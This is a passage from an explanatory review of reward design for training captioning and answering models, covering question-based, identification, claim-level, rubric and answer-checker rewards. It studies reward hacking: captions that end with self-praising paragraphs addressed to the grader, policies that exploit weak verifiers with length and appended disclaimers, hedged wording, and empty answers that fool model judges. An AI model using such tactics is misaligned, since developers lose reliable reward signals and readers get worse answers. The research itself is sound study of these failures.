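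Training made the captions more useful. The average score on Prism's video questions rose from 41.2 to 47.5, above the 46.0 for Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a far larger model from the same family. A 4-billion-parameter video model trained on the new captions averaged 45.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6 when trained on GPT-4o's captions of the same videos. The gain averaged 13.4 points on the three benchmarks about locating events in time and 2.0 on the other five, so the explicit timestamps probably account for much of the benefit.

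Accuracy suffered, however. The researchers had a language model compare the captions with detailed references. Recall is the share of the reference's details that a caption includes, and precision is the share of the caption's details that are judged correct:

| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
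| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Suppose each correct detail in a caption matches one detail in the reference. For every 100 objects in the reference, the untrained model would name about 30 correctly and 7 incorrectly, and the trained model about 55 correctly and 23 incorrectly. Xing and colleagues call this a natural trade-off of denser captions. They add that a caption can lose precision by mentioning something true that the reference omits. This may explain part of the fall in precision, but they acknowledge that the longer captions also contain occasional hallucinations. The reward does not penalize false details that no question covers.

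### A separate check for false statements

*Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026) adds such a penalty. Its method, MVRCap, gives equal weight to question answering, factual accuracy and length.

MVRCap uses far more questions than CapRL, so fewer of a caption's statements go unchecked. It has 205,000 questions for 5,000 videos, or about 41 per video, in six categories: the people and objects, their actions, the order of events, the camera work, the setting, and the style. A language model tries to answer them from the caption alone. The reward averages the results within each category and then across the six, so listing more objects can't make up for leaving out the camera work.

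The same language model grades the caption's factual accuracy by comparing it with a reference caption. It lowers the grade for invented objects, contradictory actions or events in the wrong order, depending on how severe they are. The length penalty begins at 1,024 tokens, half of CapRL++'s threshold, and reaches its maximum at 1,280.

Each part of the reward improved the captions. On CAPability, a benchmark for correctness and thoroughness, the full method reached an F1 score of 55.2. The score was 52.9 without the questions, 53.2 without the factual check and 54.5 without the length penalty.

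MVRCap therefore goes further than CapRL++ in addressing false claims that no question tests, but it again relies on a model to grade captions. That model isn't given the video, so if a caption mentions a red car that the reference omits, the model cannot check whether the car is real. It is instructed to look for contradictions rather than mere differences, which protects true additions but may also let plausible inventions through.

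The reward has no term for fluency either. MVRCap instead relies on an earlier training stage, in which the captioning model imitates 4,000 detailed captions, and on a KL penalty that keeps the model close to how it was at the end of that stage.

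## Captions rewarded for identifying their subject or for each correct claim

A reward based on questions needs good questions, and current models cannot reliably write them for some subjects. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LineupRL* with time series, which are measurements taken one after another, such as hourly electricity demand. Their captioning model receives each series as a line chart and describes how it moves. The reward depends on whether a reader who has only the caption can pick the right series out of four.

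They require a captioning reward to resist reward hacking, to need no more understanding of time series than current models have, and to favour the important and distinctive features of a series.

### Picking a series out of a line-up

The captioning model starts as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The charts it captions have a few numbers along the axes but none at the data points. The verifier is a text-only model with 14 billion parameters that stays unchanged during training. It receives the caption and four candidate series printed as numbers, and picks the one the caption describes.

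The verifier answers four times, with the true series in a different place each time, so that a preference for one position cannot distort the reward. If $O_p$ is the list with the true series in position $p$, and $R(c, O_p)$ is the position the verifier picks after reading caption $c$, the reward is

$$r(c) = 2 \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{p=1}^{4} \mathbb{1}\left[R(c, O_p) = p\right]$$

A caption that leads to the right series in three of the four placements earns a reward of 1.5. Training compares each caption's reward with the average for seven other captions of the same chart and uses no KL penalty.

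Self-praise does not help a caption here, because it does not help the verifier distinguish one series from another. Even a caption that reads "the answer is A" would be right in only one placement out of four, no better than guessing.

### Four ways to train the same model

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model separately by imitating captions from a 72-billion-parameter model, by using a question-answering reward in the style of CapRL, and by using a judge's grade from 1 to 10 as the reward. The 14-billion-parameter model that served as the verifier also answered the questions and gave the grades, so the three reinforcement learning runs differ mainly in the form of the reward.

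*Entailment* is the share of reference captions that follow from the generated caption, according to a separate language-inference model. In the identification test, two language models not used in training pick the series a caption describes from four candidates, so random guessing would score 0.25. In the forecasting test, a small model predicts the next 16 values from the caption alone, and lower error is better. BEDTime and CaTS-Bench are benchmarks for describing time series.

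| Training | Entailment, BEDTime | Entailment, CaTS-Bench | Identification, BEDTime | Forecasting error, electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.296 | 0.352 | 0.550 | 0.58 |
| Imitation | 0.281 | 0.408 | 0.570 | 0.35 |
| Question answering | 0.286 | 0.299 | 0.448 | 0.33 |
| Judge's grade | 0.118 | 0.033 | 0.544 | 0.34 |
| LineupRL | 0.400 | 0.611 | 0.709 | 0.20 |

LineupRL did best on all four measures. It also beat the 72-billion-parameter model on the first three, where the larger model scored 0.320, 0.440 and 0.605. Each trained model comes from a single run, so a repeat could change the numbers, but the gaps in entailment are large.

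The judge had access to the true values and was instructed to give generic descriptions the lowest grade and not to reward length. Even so, 99.9 per cent of the captions in this run ended with a paragraph addressed to the grader. These paragraphs made up 43.8 per cent of the captions' text. One caption claimed that anyone reading it could recreate the chart exactly. LineupRL's captions contained no such paragraphs. After about 400 steps, almost every caption in the judge run received the top grade, so the grades provided no further training signal.

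The low entailment scores probably exaggerate the damage in that run. Forecasts based on its captions were much better than those based on the untrained model's, so the captions still contained useful facts about the series. The self-praise may have confused the inference model.

### Why the questions failed

A vision-language model wrote 95,329 multiple-choice questions about the charts. Zhang and colleagues then had a program check each one against the raw numbers, with a language model choosing which measurements to make. The check confirmed the vision-language model's answer for only 27.9 per cent of the questions. Another 21.5 per cent had a different correct answer, and the rest were ambiguous, impossible to settle from the numbers or wrong.

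The surviving questions were also narrow. The question writer saw only the chart, where exact values are hard to read, so its instructions ruled out questions about exact values. In 99.4 per cent of the surviving questions, the four options were time ranges. A caption could therefore earn the full reward by stating when things happened, without saying how high or low the series went. One caption from this run mentions 21 positions in time and no values.

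The policy learned what it was rewarded for. The share of held-out questions answered correctly from its captions rose from 28.7 to 61.9 per cent, but identification on BEDTime fell from 0.550 to 0.448.

This is stronger evidence against these questions than against question answering in general. The raw numbers were available, so a program could have written questions about the values and computed the answers. Photographs have no such record, but models are much better at writing questions about them.

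### Choosing the wrong answers

The three wrong candidates, or distractors, largely determine what the model learns from the reward. When Zhang and colleagues made distractors by shuffling, reversing, or cutting up and rearranging the true series, the verifier picked the true series 72.5 per cent of the time without a caption, so an empty caption would have earned almost three quarters of the maximum reward. The verifier could probably rule out many of the altered copies because they did not look like real measurements.

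They therefore use other real series of the same length as distractors. For each true series, they find the eight that are closest in mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, excluding any that share with it a run of values longer than a fifth of its length. Every training step draws three of the eight, so captions cannot adapt to one fixed set. The evaluation used similarly chosen distractors, and without a caption the two models that had to identify the true series were right only 18 to 29 per cent of the time, close to chance.

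The similarity of the distractors determines how much a caption has to contain. The next table compares these distractors with ones drawn at random from series of the same length. The first column gives reward accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The next two columns give averages for BEDTime and CaTS-Bench, and the last gives an average over four datasets, relative to LineupRL.

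| Distractors | Reward accuracy | Entailment | Identification | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.872 | 0.506 | 0.797 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.982 | 0.354 | 0.704 | 1.21 |

Random distractors produced higher reward but worse captions. If the true series stays around 60 and the distractors stay around 5, 200 and 3,000, "values of about 60" is enough to identify it, but if all four series stay around 60, the caption has to describe the true one's shape. A developer who chose between the two designs by training reward would have picked the one that produced worse captions.

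Making the test harder in other ways did not always help. With eight candidates instead of four, identification on BEDTime rose from 0.709 to 0.790, but entailment fell from 0.400 to 0.340 on BEDTime and from 0.611 to 0.391 on CaTS-Bench. The captions may have become better at distinguishing a series from its neighbours but worse as general descriptions.

These two aims can conflict. The verifier identified the right series only about 40 per cent of the time when given BEDTime's own reference captions, many of which are short remarks, such as "the line falls near the end". A good short description can therefore earn little reward.

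The verifier also has to be capable enough to provide a useful reward. Training with verifiers of 7 and 3 billion parameters gave entailment scores of 0.287 and 0.270 on BEDTime, slightly below the untrained model's score. Matching a caption to numbers may be easier than writing questions or grading, but these small verifiers could not do it well enough.

### False statements that cost nothing

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not require every statement in a caption to be true. Suppose the true series peaks at step 7 and the three distractors peak at steps 2, 3 and 11. A caption that gives the correct peak but the wrong starting value will probably still lead the verifier to the right series. The wrong value lowers the reward only if it makes a distractor look like a better match.

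Rewards for separate claims address this by checking each statement in a caption individually. The drawback is that a model usually has to decide whether each one is true.

### Comparing a caption with a reference

In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge receives the image, the new caption and Gemini's reference caption. It lists the differences between the two captions and checks each against the image. Either caption can be right, or both, or neither, so the judge uses the reference only to find what to check.

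For each error, on either side, the judge also assigns a severity level. False claims are the most severe, missing or incomplete facts come next, and faults of style are minor. The default weights are 1.6, 1.25 and 1. If $E_A$ is the total weight of the new caption's errors, $E_B$ that of the reference's errors and $D$ the number of differences, the *relative* reward is

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{1.6\,D}$$

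with the last fraction kept between −1 and 1. The *actor-only* reward leaves out the reference's errors:

$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}$$

Take the dog photograph again. Suppose that the reference mentions the dog and the ball but wrongly calls the red sofa orange. Four captions that get the sofa right would then score as follows:

| The caption also mentions | Relative reward | Actor-only reward |
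|---|---|---|
| The child | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Neither ball nor child | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| The ball and the child | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The ball | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unlike CapRL's reward in the same example, both formulas penalise the invented child, even though nobody wrote a question about people.

Once a caption has no errors, the actor-only reward is at its maximum, but the relative reward can still rise if the caption adds a true detail that the reference lacks, because the judge can count the omission against the reference. This fits the training results, in which the relative reward produced the longest captions, with few missing facts, while the actor-only reward produced more cautious ones.

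Both formulas divide by the number of differences, so an error lowers the reward less when there are more differences. One invented child gives an actor-only reward of 0.5 if it is one of two differences, and 0.9 if it is one of ten. A policy could therefore partly offset an invention by adding true details that the reference does not contain.

### Guards against empty comparisons and hedging

If the judge finds no differences, the denominator in the actor-only formula is zero. Counting this as a perfect result would favour short, noncommittal captions that give the judge little to disagree with. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore gives any caption with no differences a fixed neutral reward under both formulas.

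Hedging is another way to avoid errors. "A toy, possibly a ball" is harder to fault than "a ball". Under the judge's instructions, such wording is an error when the image is clear, and a program applies a further penalty. The program counts expressions on a fixed list, including "possibly", "appears" and "roughly". It allows one for every 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one. A 180-word caption with seven hedges has five too many and keeps 61 per cent of its reward.

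With this penalty, the number of listed hedging expressions fell from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words. Invented details fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per image, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. So the policy did not simply replace its hedges with false claims. But a fixed list cannot cover every form of hedging, and it also penalises hedges that express genuine uncertainty.

### What the claim rewards achieved

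The severity weights let developers choose between inventions and omissions. These results are for the relative reward without the program's hedging penalty:

| Weights (minor, medium, severe) | Invented details per image | Missing facts per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The relative reward also improved several skills that had worsened when the judge gave one overall grade. The score for counting objects rose from 44.1 to 49.8, and the score for spatial relations rose from 57.9 to 64.2. Both ended slightly above the scores of Gemini (48.5 and 62.8), which wrote the policy's references and judged its captions.

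Training still had to stop early when the reward checked each claim separately. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports results from step 200 for every reward because further training made the models worse.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on Gemini's judgments, because Gemini judged the captions in training and later counted the errors. GPT-5.2's counts of invented details had a rank correlation of 0.65 with Gemini's for the captioning model before reinforcement learning, but only 0.45 and 0.46 for the two models trained on claim rewards. The paper attributes the fall to subtler errors, which are harder to judge. But the correlation could also have fallen because the models learned to make errors that Gemini overlooks. The human check of Gemini's labels cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the paper does not report the check's results separately for captions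 from before and after training.

### Precision, recall and language

In *BalCapRL*, Ye and colleagues also use a reference caption, but they score accuracy, coverage and writing separately. A language model splits both captions into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. *Precision* is the share of the new caption's claims that pass two tests, and *recall* is the share of the reference's claims that the new caption covers. The writing score averages a model's ratings of clarity, fluency and coherence.

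To count towards precision, a claim must be true of the image and *pointable*, meaning that a person could physically point to what it describes. Suppose a caption of the dog photograph mentions a brown dog, a red sofa, a blue ball, a child and a peaceful atmosphere. The first three claims pass, but there is no child in the photograph and nobody can point to an atmosphere, so precision is 0.6. If the policy stops mentioning the atmosphere, precision rises to 0.75.

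The three scores vary by different amounts. If recall differs by 0.2 between captions of the same image and precision by only 0.02, recall dominates their sum. Ye and colleagues therefore normalise each score separately within the group of captions before combining them.

A further rule controls length. The language score counts only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. Outside that range it becomes zero:

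$$\tilde R_{\text{ling}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{ling}} & \text{if } 0.5 \le \text{length ratio} \le 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Within the range, the rule does not push captions towards any particular length.

The main version raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores on all three benchmarks that Ye and colleagues had used to test CapRL. DCScore (correctness and completeness) rose from 43.3 to 50.8, CaptionQA (question answering) from 70.0 to 75.0, and CapArena (paired comparisons) from −34.0 to −3.8. CapRL still scored well above the new method on CaptionQA, the test closest to CapRL's own reward. The new method also improved all three scores for two 7-billion-parameter models.

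### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributes, Ye and colleagues repeated the training with parts removed or changed. These runs weight the three scores equally, so the full version differs slightly from the one above:

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
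| No precision score | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall score | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No pointability test | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Scores added before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Older, weaker reference captions | 46.8 | 73.6 | −17.3 | 152 |

Without the pointability test, scores on all three benchmarks fell below the untrained model's. One caption from this run, for an image of three stone blocks, is mostly about serenity, balance and the enduring beauty of nature. A model checking each claim might well accept such remarks as true, so a policy can raise its precision by adding more of them. However, Ye and colleagues concede that the pointability test undervalues reasonable inferences from general knowledge. It may also discourage useful statements about absence, such as that a room is empty.

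Removing the precision score lowered DCScore by almost 11 points but hardly changed the CapArena results. CapArena compares overall quality, and it evidently reflected little of the loss of accuracy. A developer who relied on CapArena alone might conclude that checking claims was unnecessary.

When the researchers used the dataset's older, poor-quality captions as references, DCScore and CaptionQA results were lower than when they dropped the recall score altogether.

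The length rule mattered most for short captions. Without it, the average length fell to 81, because a policy can maintain its precision by writing less. An upper limit alone did not stop this. With the lower limit in place, raising the upper limit from two to three times the reference length increased the average length to 313 and lowered the CapArena score from −19.0 to −62.7, although DCScore rose by 2 points.

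### A checker no stronger than the captioner

*CCCaption*, by Tang and colleagues, combines question answering with a check of each caption's separate claims. Four vision-language models write the questions, about ten per image, and a filter removes those that are too similar to the rest. The resulting questions should cover more of the image than one model's would. To check accuracy, the method splits each caption into at most five claims, and a model scores each claim against the image.

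Accuracy makes up 95 per cent of the total reward, because inventions are rare and accuracy scores therefore differ little between captions. On images of text, training on both accuracy and questions raised the share of questions answerable from the captions from 50.2 to 55.3 per cent, and accuracy from 82.3 to 83.1. Training on accuracy alone lowered the share to 40.5 per cent. Training on questions alone lowered it to 47.9 per cent and slightly reduced accuracy.

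However, average accuracy over nine datasets rose only from 70.2 to 70.6. One reason may be that Qwen3-VL-2B, the model that training starts from, also checks the claims, so it may well share the captioning model's mistakes.

### What is left to a model's judgement

All four methods use a model to compute the reward, but they leave different decisions to it:

| Method | Recorded before training | Decided by a model for each caption |
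|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Which series the chart shows | Which candidate the caption describes |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | A model's reference caption | The differences, which side is right, and how severe each error is |
| Ye and colleagues | A model's reference caption | The claims, their truth and pointability, the overlap with the reference, and the quality of the writing |
| Tang and colleagues | Questions and answers from four models | Whether the caption answers the questions, the claims, and their truth |

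Only LineupRL has an answer key that no model wrote. Its verifier can misread a caption, but it cannot change which series is correct. In the other three methods, a model judges whether a claim is true, so any false claim it reliably accepts can earn a reward.

A policy could still learn wording that suits one verifier, but scores from other models suggest that this happened little, if at all. Identification on BEDTime improved by 0.12 with the training verifier and by an average of 0.16 with the two models that Zhang and colleagues kept out of training. The evidence is weaker for the reverse task, in which a model sees one series and picks its caption from four. Scores improved clearly with the same two models but hardly at all with two others, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. The latter two scored not far above chance on BEDTime for all the chart-reading models, so they may have been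 poor at the task.

The method is harder to apply to photographs. A time series can be printed as numbers for a text-only verifier. Zhang and colleagues withheld the charts from their verifier because vision-language models read charts poorly and would have made the reward noisier. Identifying a photograph requires a model that can process images, and earlier work on image captions used trained retrieval networks for this. The choice of distractors would matter just as much. If the other three photographs also show brown dogs on red sofas, mentioning the blue ball helps a caption only if some of them lack one, and inventing a child hurts it only if one of them contains a child.

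## Rubrics and answer checkers as rewards

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no recorded answer to check against, and a judge's single grade is easy to exploit. A *rubric* replaces that grade with a list of separate criteria that an answer either meets or does not. Ban and colleagues used such checklists for images. Developers have tried rubrics for text in subjects such as medicine, where a good answer has to be accurate, complete and safe.

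Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used GRPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about as many science questions. Stronger models had written a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. During training, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, judged the answers. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer $y$ to question $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

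$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A verifiable reward is then a rubric with only one criterion.

### One medical answer scored by hand

One of the questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full deficit as 40 × 65 × 0.3, or 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

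Suppose a model replies: "Base deficit × weight × 0.3 gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours." Gunjal and colleagues gave each category of criterion a fixed weight, and with those weights the reply scores as follows:

| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
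| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation before the smaller dose | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the man's weight and his three blood values | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Says that the deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The weights of the criteria it meets add up to 3.6, out of a total of 5.3, so the reward is 0.68.

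A careless judge could easily give a higher reward. The reply uses the man's weight but none of his blood values, and if the judge accepts this as enough, the reward rises to 0.81. If the judge also assumes that the smaller dose is for safety, which isn't stated in the reply, the reward rises to 0.94. Even a careful judge would not lower the reward if the reply went on to make a false claim about the man's kidneys, because no criterion covers such a claim.

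Gunjal and colleagues got better results than with the weighted sum when the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one grade from 1 to 10. Compared with a grade given without a rubric, this method improved scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

Much of the improvement may come from the reference answers. In a separate experiment with HealthBench questions, a model trained on plain grades scored 23.9 per cent. The score rose to 31.7 per cent when the judge saw a reference answer, and to 35.9 per cent when it used a rubric written from the reference. With a rubric written without the reference, the score was 32.0 per cent, hardly better than with the reference alone. GPT-4o-mini also judged the main results, so those could partly reflect the model learning to write answers that this judge scores highly.

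### Gains under a weak verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gain from rubric training remains when a better judge grades the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the model that decides which criteria an answer meets, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run.

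Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. A criterion counted as met only if all three marked it as met. This *reference reward* was not used in training.

Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92 per cent of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9 per cent in medicine and 75.8 per cent in science, and most of its errors were crediting criteria that the panel judged unmet. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8 per cent of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4 per cent.

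With the weak verifier, the training reward rose until the end or very nearly so, but the reference reward levelled off. The next table shows the reference reward in the two weak-verifier runs, and HealthBench scores for both medical runs:

| Training step | Medical reference reward, weak verifier | Science reference reward, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
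|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Training with the weak verifier left the model well above its starting scores. But the second half of training added almost nothing, and on HealthBench it undid about a fifth of the earlier gain (the paper's text gives 25 per cent, but its scores work out to 19). A developer watching only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop.

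Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the apparent progress was false by examining the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With the weak verifier, it rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher reference rewards under the weak verifier, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

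The share of credits that are wrong can rise even if a model is not getting better at exploiting its verifier. Suppose the number of wrong credits stays at 6 per check, while the number of deserved credits falls from 9 to 3 because the model has stopped improving. The wrong share then rises from 40 to 67 per cent. A growing gap between the training reward and the reference reward is better evidence of reward hacking.

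The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical experts, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, the strong verifier GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Because the panel was barely closer to the experts than the strong verifier was, some of the "exploitation" under the strong verifier may be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges.

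### How verifiers misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0 per cent, the criterion asked for several things and the answer contained only some of them, like the missing blood values in the bicarbonate example.
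- In 34.6 per cent, the verifier credited something that the answer had left unsaid, like the reason for the smaller dose.
- In 29.4 per cent, the answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic but not what the criterion asked for.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training or between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors come from basic limits of checking rubrics with a model, not from the blind spots of one model. However, OpenAI made both verifiers and the models that described and sorted the errors, so verifiers from other companies might fail differently.

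Instructing the verifier to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet was not enough. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might work better, though it would not address content that the verifier infers.

### A diagnostic that needs no judge

The panel takes a lot of compute because three large models have to grade every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalisation gap*, which they calculate from the policy's own probabilities.

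They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. Then they calculate how probable the same policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is the average over all answers $o$ of

$$\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)$$

Suppose the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, so the gap is −0.4. If later training raises the average without the rubric to −1.0, the gap shrinks to −0.2. A gap close to zero means the policy answers much as it would if it could read the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates a per-token KL divergence between the two ways of answering.

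The rubric-guided answers are a useful standard because they score much higher on the rubric than anything produced by training against the weak verifier. In medicine, the untrained model had a reference reward of 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the highest value that training reached without it. The answers the policy writes without the rubric should move towards this standard if training teaches it to meet the criteria, but stop getting closer if training teaches it tricks that work only on the verifier.

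In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise early in training can easily correlate this strongly, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak, which under the weak verifiers was around the middle of training. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training. Longer answers do not explain the result, because answers grew most in the weak-verifier runs, where the gap stopped shrinking. However, each combination of subject and verifier had only one run.

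The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because rubric-guided answers serve as the ideal. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the answers had become worse by other standards.

### A rubric that omits what matters

For that run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models to 500 questions. On 432 of them neither way of judging produced a tie. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 of these. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 355. (The percentages in the paper's text are slightly lower than these counts imply.)

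The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is the way the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria against errors and unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts that a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

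During training, the share of "contain something" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Disclaimers, which a model can simply append, rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contained more claims and therefore more false ones, much like the captions in *CapRL*.

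Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. The judges without a rubric were also not neutral, since their instructions emphasised what the rubrics neglected. They were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No physicians compared the two models' answers. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench questions, which fits the explanation, since HealthBench gives 22.5 per cent of its weight to errors and unwanted content.

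The two causes of reward hacking need different remedies. Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A better verifier makes the reward match the rubric more closely, but it does not correct differences between the rubric and what readers want.

Adding criteria about likely mistakes may not fix an incomplete rubric. When Gunjal and colleagues removed their "pitfall" criteria, which describe such mistakes, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suspect that a model writes these criteria badly because it has to predict which mistakes another model will make.

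A later defence, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy has no fixed list to exploit, but it cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of detecting reward hacking by planting known biases in a judge, so that the researchers can identify when a policy starts to exploit those biases.

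### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Many mathematics problems have a single known answer, so they don't need a rubric. But a checker still has to determine whether a model's answer is equivalent to the known one. A *rule-based matcher* does this with hand-written rules. It may fail to match equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matchers on answers to problems from four training sets. They judged the matchers against verdicts from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 1,000. When a matcher accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99 per cent of the time. But the matchers accepted only 86 per cent of correct answers on average, and 78 per cent on one of the harder sets. On general science questions, one matcher accepted 47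 per cent of correct answers.

Answer checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write. GRPO makes a wrongly rejected answer less probable whenever another answer in its group earns credit.

A language model can recognise more forms of an answer than a rule-based matcher can. Huang and colleagues combined the two in a hybrid checker, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecks every answer the matcher rejects. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each checker. Its average score over six benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the matcher alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid, which took about a quarter more training time.

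*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also reports that using a strong model as the checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. The benefit is probably smaller for competition problems with plain numerical answers, which rule-based checkers already handle well.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model for checking. Among answers that the matcher had rejected, it now recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6. They found that fine-tuned checkers can be easier to exploit despite their higher accuracy. As in Raychev and colleagues' experiments with story judges, a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of examples was a poor guide to how well it would work in training.

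### Checkers that accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from a training run that collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The checker, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, still marked them as correct, even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

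The researchers then gave ten such empty answers, including a blank space and a single colon, to a range of checkers on five sets of questions. They also measured the checkers' accuracy on VerifyBench, a collection of ordinary answers with human-checked verdicts:

| Checker | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one empty answer on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
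| Rule-based matcher | 67.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
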